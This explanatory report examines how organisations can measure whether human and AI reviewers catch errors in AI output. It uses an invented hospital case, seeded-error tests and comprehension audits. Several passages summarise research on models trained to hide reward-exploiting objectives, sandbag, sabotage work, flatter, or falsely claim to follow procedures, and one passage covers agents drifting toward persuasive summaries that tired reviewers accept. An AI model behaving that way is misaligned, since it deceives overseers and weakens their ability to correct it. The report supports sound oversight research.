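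Trace viewers are for agents that take many steps, whose raw logs may be long and hard to follow. *AgentStepper* (2026) presents an interactive debugger for agents that write software. In one of its test cases, an agent failed to fix a fault in a Java library because a bug in the program running the agent blocked its changes. A reviewer who saw only the unchanged library might have blamed the model.

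A customer can rarely trace a behaviour to training data, unless the vendor trained the model further on the customer's own documents. If the hospital had supplied 5,000 old summaries for that training, it could search them for patients who moved between wards and check whether those summaries left out the same drugs. Customers are even less able to use methods that inspect a model's internal representations. One such method, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal signals into features, which software can label with short descriptions. Another, the activation oracle, is a second model that developers train to answer questions about those signals.

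### Tests with human users

Researchers have tested few of these tools on people who did not already know the fault. Two early experiments suggest why that matters. In the first, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw dog photographs, the model's predictions and heat maps of the parts of each photograph that influenced the model, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it.

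One faulty model had learned to recognise animals by the background of the photograph. The heat maps emphasised the background, and most testers noticed that the highlighting was not where they expected. Yet the median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the kind of heat map, and some testers still recommended the model. Testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see its wrong predictions. Heat maps therefore added little for faults already visible in the output, and testers did not act on them decisively when the fault was hidden.

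Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) report the later experiment in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on irrelevant signals in the images, and gave the other group no warning. The table gives the median ratings.

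| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No explanation led people to reject the faulty model conclusively without a warning, and only concept scores led them to reject it after one. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a feature that the user names, such as a striped pattern, so the user must already suspect that feature. People who saw influential training examples rated every model 3, so these examples did not help them tell sound models from faulty ones. In separate computer tests, heat maps highlighted a hospital's tag on X-rays even when the model was not relying on it. The hospital would do better to form a suspicion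 by reducing the input, and then test it with an explanation.

More direct comparisons have had better results. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Olson and colleagues with a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship's position. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they watched altered game situations. The fault was severe and visible in play, which probably made it easier to find than an occasional omission in a long document.

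Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested similar cases as an aid to people judging a model's predictions. They showed 98 people 36 handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants were not expected to know. The model had misread half of the digits. Each digit came with three examples of the digit the model had predicted. One group saw the examples closest to the digit in question, and the other saw examples chosen to be typical of the predicted digit.

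Typical examples raised the share of correct judgements from 65% to 70% and cut the average time from 15.7 to 12.9 seconds. They probably make a misreading easier to see because a wrongly labelled digit looks out of place beside them. But every group saw examples, so the study can't show whether examples help at all, only which ones worked better. The participants also didn't expect their own knowledge to help, whereas a doctor might recognise a wrong drug without seeing other patients' cases.

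The evidence for trace viewers is mixed. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual display of coding agents' traces with an ordinary terminal log, using ten traces and one multiple-choice question about each. It reports that the display helped people understand the traces and locate errors more effectively and efficiently. However, multiple-choice questions show people what to look for, while real reviewers have no list of possible faults. The evaluation of *TraceView* (2026) collected design feedback from five computer science researchers on how clear and useful they found a viewer, but did not test whether it helped them find more faults.

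*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues with a less favourable result. People found basic traces cumbersome for checking an agent's work, and an interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. As with explanations, the hospital should therefore judge a viewer by the faults that its engineers find using it.

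### The search for a hidden objective

Some faults are tendencies of the whole model that no single output reveals. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find such a fault. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of the four found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). An investigation can therefore succeed, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

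*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later, harder contest about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team of three or four people prepared the models, and a similar team had to identify the ones that were sandbagging. For a clear win, the second team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagging model and at 50% or less for every sound one, and give a referee understandable evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

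People can also work with an AI agent. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of its tests, and a researcher given two hours to judge the five models classified them all correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

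The agent had usually flagged the incriminating behaviour in individual transcripts, but that evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The hospital could miss the ward-move fault in the same way if it looked only at its average error rate. But the researcher faced an easy version of the problem, because Treutlein and colleagues did not train the models to hide what they were doing. The researcher also normally audits Anthropic's models, so a hospital employee would have much less practice.

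### Tests with AI agents as users

Teams of experts are expensive, and people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Researchers therefore also test tools by giving them to AI agents, which can start each attempt afresh. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent tried to find the hidden objective from the 2025 exercise. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. To succeed, the agent needed to search the training data and use tools for inspecting the model's internals. The researchers had developed the agent on this exercise, so its success rate may be lower on others.

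Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools more widely, on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or inventing citations. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
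| Answers with the model's internal signals pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied texts from a helper model for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that produced useful evidence did not always help the agent. It sometimes ignored a tool, followed false leads or failed to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. The honesty tool, for instance, often made models report faults they did not have. On the models hardest to investigate, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points.

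The best tool did not use the model's internals, which is encouraging for customers. But it required sending text to the model outside the usual chat format, which a hospital may not be able to do if it can reach its model only through a vendor's product.

Three more experiments also found mixed results from inspecting a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues asked agents to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and found no benefit from three tools that read internal signals. The tools' output often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the output of one tool identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. *Pando* (2026) found that ordinary prompting did at least as well as internal methods when a model explained itself faithfully. When the explanations were missing or misleading, a method that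 measures the influence of each part of the input helped. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in clinical models. Three internal tools helped it find racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding age bias.

Some ways of planting a fault leave unusually clear marks inside a model, which may explain why some internal tools did well in the earlier tests. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted, so their result is probably closer to what a reviewer of an ordinary product would face. None of these results shows how much the same tools would help a person. Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes fail where a human would not, for example by losing track during a long investigation.

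In August 2026 Rachum and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which an explanation earns credit only if it helps someone repair a fault. They have not yet run it. A coding agent would receive a deliberately broken AI system and one explanation method, and would have to repair the system. Its score would be

repair score = (performance after repair − broken performance) / (sound performance − broken performance),

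with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any above 1 counted as 1. Another agent would attempt the same repair without the explanation, and the difference between their scores would measure what the explanation added. Rachum and colleagues predict that some methods will make repairs worse by reporting a true symptom that is not the cause.

The hospital could use the same measure with its own engineers. Its tool mentions the blood thinner in 91% of summaries for patients who have moved and in 99% of summaries for other patients. If engineers with a trace viewer raised the 91% to 97%, they would close 6 of the 8 percentage points between the two groups, for a repair score of 75%. If engineers without the viewer reached 95%, they would score 50%, and the viewer would have added 25 percentage points to the score.

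## Measuring the review and acting on the result

Every catch rate given so far for the invented hospital has been an assumption. Suppose the hospital now employs twelve doctors to check all 300 drafts a day, and its assurance case assumes that they catch 80% of the errors. To find out whether they do, the hospital has to give the doctors drafts containing errors it already knows about and count how many of those errors they find.

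### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A clinician who does not review drafts adds one error to each of 50 sound drafts. Half of the errors are wrong statements, such as a doubled dose, and half are omissions, such as a missing allergy. The doctors know the hospital runs such tests, but not which drafts contain the errors. The software withdraws every altered draft after review, so an error the doctors miss cannot reach a patient.

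The doctors find 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%. With so few errors, luck could have moved the result several points either way. If *p* is the observed share and *n* is the number of seeded errors, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

[*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] / (1 + 3.84/*n*),

or about 46% to 72%. The planned 80% lies well outside it. Doctors who really caught 80% of errors would find 30 or fewer only about once in a thousand such tests.

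So even with all 300 drafts checked, 4.8 faulty summaries go out each day instead of 2.4, a residual error rate of 1.6% instead of 0.8%. At the ends of the interval, the number would be 3.3 or 6.5 a day.

The hospital should spread the 50 seeded drafts over many days. Adding them all on one day would raise the share of faulty drafts from 4% to about 18%, and doctors who keep seeing errors may check more carefully than usual. Adding three a day would take 17 days and raise the share to only about 5%.

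The hospital should also decide in advance what counts as failure. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says it expects organisations to document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in a test plan. The hospital might decide to act if the doctors find fewer than 35 of the 50 errors. Doctors who catch 80% of errors would fail that test about 3% of the time, and doctors who catch 60% would fail about 90% of the time.

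The interval treats each seeded error as a separate trial. If two of the twelve doctors accounted for most of the misses, the true uncertainty would be larger, and retraining the other ten would achieve little.

### Comparing seeded errors with real ones

The result also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the doctors found 20 of the 25 wrong statements but only 10 of the 25 omissions. In the earlier example, eight of the day's 12 real errors were wrong statements and four were omissions. Weighting the two catch rates by that mix gives an overall catch rate of 67% instead of 60%, which means the doctors would miss four faulty summaries a day instead of 4.8.

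Seeded errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones of the same kind. A clinician who invents an error may make it too obvious, and errors that doctors rejected in the past are ones that somebody was able to find. Seeded errors are probably best based on real ones that got past a doctor and were discovered later, perhaps by a pharmacist or a patient.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers a way to measure the resemblance. The article is about software security and reports no experiment, but the measure applies to any reviewer:

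ratio = miss rate on the model's own errors / miss rate on seeded errors.

A ratio of 1 means the reviewers miss real and seeded errors equally often. A ratio above 1 means the seeded test makes them look better than they are. Ghanem expects the ratio to rise when reviewers see the machine's answer before forming their own view, because they may adopt its assumptions. The evidence for this is indirect so far.

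To calculate the ratio, the hospital needs to know which real errors its doctors missed. A panel of senior clinicians could re-examine 500 randomly chosen drafts without knowing the first verdicts. The sample must include drafts that the doctors rejected, or the panel won't see the errors they caught. Suppose the panel finds 20 real errors and the doctors had missed 11 of them, or 55%. The ratio is then 55% / 40%, or about 1.4. But with only 20 errors, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, so the hospital cannot yet conclude that real errors are harder to spot. The work would take the panel 100 hours.

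Re-review can also mislead if the second reviewer overlooks the same errors as the first. Suppose two doctors each catch 60% of real errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. Then 45.6% of the errors will be caught by both, which is 76% of the errors the second doctor catches (45.6 / 60). A hospital that treated the second doctor's findings as complete would put the first doctor's catch rate at 76%, close to the planned 80%, when it is actually 60%. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the hospital knows about every one of them.

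### What review times and override rates can show

The hospital's software already records how long each draft stays open and whether the doctor overrides it, but neither figure gives a catch rate.

A short review time can show that a proper check did not happen. A doctor who approved a draft after 12 minutes did not read all 200 pages of the patient's record. A long review proves less, since the doctor may have left the draft open during a phone call. An average can also hide a rushed review, because two minutes on one draft and 22 on the next give the same average as 12 minutes on each. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that do not rise when the work becomes more complex.

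The override rate combines correct rejections with false alarms:

override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + [(1 − error rate) × false alarm rate].

The table shows three groups of reviewers who would all produce a 4% override rate at the hospital. That rate might look ideal because it equals the error rate.

| Reviewers | Faulty drafts rejected (of 12) | Sound drafts rejected (of 288) | Override rate | Catch rate |
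|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 12 | 0 | 4% | 100% |
| Are right about half their rejections | 6 | 6 | 4% | 50% |
| Reject drafts at random | about 0.5 | about 11.5 | 4% | 4% |

An override rate of zero is more informative. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. But a rate of zero can also occur by chance when the number of drafts is small. A doctor who catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms would still reject none of 100 drafts about 4% of the time.

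A falling override rate is ambiguous too, because the model may have improved or the doctors may be paying less attention. If the doctors still catch the same share of seeded errors, the model has probably improved. The ICO also expects organisations to log the reason for each override, which would let the hospital check whether it was justified.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge staff performance. The measures also become less reliable once people treat them as targets (Goodhart's law). If the hospital rewarded long reviews, doctors could leave drafts open, and if it rewarded overrides, they could reject sound drafts.

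### Ability to judge and readiness to reject

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or simply by rejecting more drafts. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, and signal detection theory can separate these two explanations.

Imagine that every draft gives the doctor an impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty drafts look worse on average, but some sound drafts look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. The doctor's ability is the distance between the two averages, and the doctor's readiness to reject depends on how bad a draft must look before the doctor sends it back. If the impressions of both kinds of draft follow bell curves of equal width, then

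ability *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

reluctance to reject *c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A higher *c* means that a draft must look worse before the doctor rejects it.

To use the formulas, the hospital has to count both the seeded errors its doctors find and the sound drafts they reject. Suppose they reject 5% of sound drafts. The table compares their results with two ways of reaching the planned 80%.

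| Reviewers | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sound drafts rejected a day | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 60% | 5% | 14 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Same ability, readier to reject | 80% | 14.5% | 42 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Better ability | 80% | 5% | 14 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

Training, more time or better information could improve the doctors' ability. An instruction to send back any doubtful draft may be enough to increase their readiness to reject. Handling the extra rejections would take about 300 minutes a day, at 10 minutes each. If a missed error does as much harm as 500 lost minutes, as in the earlier example, catching 2.4 more errors is worth 1,200 minutes. The hospital should therefore try the instruction before it pays for training. It would need a new test to confirm the gain, because real impressions may not follow the bell curves.

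### When nobody knows the right answer

Planting an error takes less knowledge than writing a perfect answer. Suppose the hospital's model writes a paragraph on how well a patient will cope at home. Nobody can say exactly what that paragraph should contain, but a nurse can insert a claim that the patient lives with a daughter when the record shows the patient lives alone. This tests whether doctors notice a contradicted fact, but not whether they would notice that the whole assessment was too optimistic.

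The hospital has no agreed standard for the overall assessment, which is the problem Relins and Birks describe. It cannot measure a catch rate for that assessment until it has decided how much facts, completeness, framing and relevance each matter.

Disagreement between reviewers can still set a lower limit on their error rate. If two doctors give opposite verdicts on 20% of the paragraphs, and each paragraph has a correct verdict, one of them is wrong every time they disagree. Their average error rate is therefore at least 10%. It could be much higher, because they may also agree on a wrong verdict. The hospital could also show a doctor the same paragraph again a month later. If the verdicts keep changing, a doctor's approval shows only that one doctor found the paragraph acceptable that day.

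### Conditions for an effective review

A poor test result shows that the review is failing but not why. Ghanem lists seven conditions a human review has to meet, each with an indicator an organisation can check.

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reviewers can do the task unaided and keep practising it | Unaided catch rate on seeded errors, measured periodically |
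| Time | Reviewers have at least as long as a competent check takes | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Reviewers see the evidence, its source and the model's uncertainty when they decide | Missing items in a sample of decision records |
| Judgement before verdict | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record; how often the two views differ |
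| Vigilance | Reviewers meet seeded errors and varying reliability, so they keep checking | Catch rate on seeded errors over time; override rate against the known error rate |
| Independence | Reviewers and the person accountable for the system are separate from the team that builds or runs it | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | Someone can stop the system before serious harm occurs, and has practised doing so | Time taken to stop it in drills |

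The indicators are better at revealing a failure than at proving success. A register that lists no conflicts of interest, for example, may mean only that nobody filled it in. Ghanem draws on earlier research for several of the conditions but has not tested whether an organisation that meets all seven catches more errors.

The authority to halt a system is easy to neglect because it matters only in an emergency. Suppose an update doubles the hospital's faulty summaries to 24 a day and the doctors still catch 60%. If only the vendor can switch the tool off, and takes two days to do it, about 19 faulty summaries will get past the doctors in that time.

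An experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) illustrates the information condition. Shin told AI models to follow a set procedure, such as opening each file individually. The models often agreed, but the logs showed that they had taken a shortcut. Nine people who read only the models' text identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. The sample is small, and people who suspected every session of cheating would get the same score. But a reviewer with the log can look up which files the model opened.

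### How comprehension audits work

Seeded errors test people who check outputs. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test whether the people who build an AI system understand their own work. They designed the audits for the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code.

Auditors choose one piece of research or development, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. They study its code, records and results, then examine the people who directed the work and accepted its results, regardless of how much of the work AI did. The examination resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The team gets short notice, and its members may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. The required depth varies by topic.

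| Topic | What the team must explain | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | How the parts work together, the main decisions and the data used | Thorough |
| Software | Algorithms, security, tests and how the software can fail | Thorough |
| Process | Why the team made changes and which trade-offs it considered | Thorough |
| Key findings | The results and how the team reached them | Good familiarity |
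| Analysis of results | Measurements, failures and anomalies | Good familiarity |
| Causes of the model's behaviour | Nothing beyond what the field generally understands | Limited |

The team passes if, for every important aspect, at least one member can answer adequately. It may pass conditionally, with a deadline for closing the gap, if the gap is in a less important part or arose when a colleague left. It fails if it has a single critical gap or a pattern of poor understanding in an important area. The auditors give more weight to what the team understood when it approved the work than to what its members have learned since.

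After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team closes the gap and the auditors confirm it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything and require the unit to withdraw affected releases. If the meeting is not held in time, the work is on hold until it is. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal. Individuals should not face disciplinary action or worse performance reviews.

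### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share *p* of a company's projects would fail an audit. A randomly chosen project passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of *n* independent projects pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of meeting at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Setting this equal to a target *T* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *T*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

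If a quarter of projects would fail, a 99% chance requires 17 audits. Sixteen fall just short, at 98.998%. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures for other failure rates:

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

The calculation assumes random selection, independent failures and auditors who recognise every failure. If auditors recognised only 80% of failures, the company would need 21 audits instead of 17, and 113 instead of 90. It would also need more audits if one careless team ran many of the projects, because failures would cluster.

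A clean record also doesn't show that failures are rare. Even if all 17 audits end in a pass, as many as about 16% of projects could still be failing, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bodkin and colleagues accept that random audits are slow to find rare failures, and would also let auditors choose projects that show warning signs, such as a drop in human review.

### Objections to comprehension audits

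Nobody has yet used comprehension audits in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues call the grading rules immature. They suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150. Two auditors would grade each team independently, with a target of at least 90% agreement. If the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at finding gaps. The auditors could partly solve this by also examining people who had never worked on the project, who should fail a good audit.

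The audits do not require teams to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody fully understands modern AI models. Teams might cram for an audit, though short notice and questions about old decisions would make this harder. If cramming led people to understand their work, that would be a benefit.

Staff could become scapegoats for systems they cannot control. Bodkin and colleagues answer that responsibility is collective and that the company must not punish individuals. But coworkers would know whose failed audit had delayed a release, so a formal ban on retaliation may not be enough.

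Keeping the auditors independent is a bigger problem. There are few leading AI companies, and an auditor that depends on them for income or access has a reason to be lenient. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is a law that requires external audits and bars companies from choosing their own auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit independent evaluators, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

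Some researchers would rather have AI review other AI's work. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such review to be adequate on its own. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not show that understanding the design is enough. A team could explain its design perfectly and still overlook a fault in the code, so a company would also need to plant errors and check whether reviewers catch them.

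### Choosing a response to a failed test

The hospital should first find out why its doctors missed 20 of the 50 seeded errors. It could repeat the test with new errors and no time limit. If the catch rate rises to 80%, the doctors need more time per draft. If it stays near 60%, they more likely lack knowledge or information, and extra time would be wasted.

The table compares six responses, on the assumption that the doctors catch 60% of each kind of error and that half of the day's 12 errors are about doses.

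| Response | Faulty AI drafts that still go out each day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second doctor checks every draft | 3.1, if the correlation of misses is 0.4 | Twelve more doctors |
| Use the tool for half the patients | 2.4 | Doctors write 150 summaries themselves |
| Copy the drug list from the prescription chart and let the model write the rest | 2.4, if the chart is right | New software |
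| Check doses by machine and keep the doctors | 2.6, if the machine catches 90% of dose errors | New software and its false alarms |
| Weaken the claim | 4.8 | Patients are no safer |
| Pause the tool | 0 | Doctors write all 300 summaries |

A second doctor makes most sense when the two have different expertise. Two similar doctors would still fall short of the planned 80%.

Using the tool for fewer patients halves the number of faulty AI drafts, but each patient it is still used for faces the same 1.6% risk. That risk falls only if the doctors use the extra time well or the hospital limits the tool to simple cases. For actions that people can easily undo, Ghanem suggests letting the machine act within fixed limits and auditing a sample of its actions. He predicts that at high volumes this would catch more errors than asking someone to approve every action, but he has not tested that prediction.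 The approach would not suit discharge summaries, because a patient may have taken the wrong dose before an audit finds the error.

A narrower tool prevents some errors, so doctors don't have to find them. Relins and Birks prefer narrow tools and ask organisations that choose a general-purpose model to document their reasons. The case for a narrow tool is strong for the drug list, which already exists in structured form, but weaker for the account of the patient's stay, which no simple program could write.

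Machine checks do not get tired, and ordinary software is unlikely to miss the same errors as a language model. Organisers can test them with seeded errors too. Ghanem cites the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated security systems held by the US defence research agency DARPA. Without human help, the systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws (86%) and 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The 86% does not show what share of the real flaws they found. A machine check also covers only the kinds of error that its designers thought of.

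Whatever else it does, the hospital has to weaken its claim until a new test supports the old one, although this protects nobody directly. If it uses the lower end of the confidence interval for the catch rate, it can claim a residual error rate of at most about 2.2% (4% × 0.54). Managers can then decide whether that is acceptable. The claim still assumes that the 4% error rate is right and that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

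### When to pause

A pause protects patients only if the alternative is safer. If the hospital's doctors wrote the summaries themselves, with no one checking them, and made significant errors in 3%, nine faulty summaries would go out each day, compared with 4.8 now. The pause would reduce errors only if the doctors' error rate was below 1.6%. Writing the summaries would also take 100 hours a day, at 20 minutes each, compared with 60 hours for checking drafts. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as manual or part-manual work, in case reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system's competence.

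Relins and Birks call for a pause on AI in policing because methods for evaluating it are missing, not because of a measured catch rate. They want the methods first because a police force that has paid for a system, trained its staff and publicly promised savings will find it hard to withdraw. The independent regulator they propose would decide when the evidence is good enough to end the pause. It would publish its methods and findings, and could require a new evaluation or suspend a system whenever the model changed.

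The argument about timing is persuasive, since an organisation can more easily refuse a tool it does not yet depend on. But a general pause treats very different uses alike. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), workshop participants discussed 13 police uses of AI one at a time. They responded relatively well to AI review of body-worn camera footage, because it adds accountability and does not replace an existing human process. They were much more sceptical about using AI to screen recruits, and worried that people propose human review without explaining how it would work. Their views suggest pausing first where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty and nobody can measure how well the review works, though they are not evidence that any use is safe.

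### Redesigning the tool around its reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing and replacing reviewers will not be enough if the tool itself wears them out. Their concern is AI agents, whose users must approve one action after another while following a long plan. Users tire of approving and stop looking closely, and their skills fade, as Bainbridge warned. If a developer then trains the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk, not as something they have measured.

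They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities. An agent could group related actions for a single review, request approval only when a decision needs human judgement, or require users to record their own view before showing its recommendation. Employers would add breaks, rotate staff between tasks, schedule regular practice without AI, and remove targets that reward speed. If a doctor at the hospital missed several seeded errors in a row, the software could suggest a break.

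One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and its user is expected to authorise each step. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read them. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't show that the redesign would work. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their proposals together, and they cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. The hospital could try a redesigned tool with half of its doctors and give both halves the same seeded errors. With 200 errors for each half, it would have about a 99% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%.
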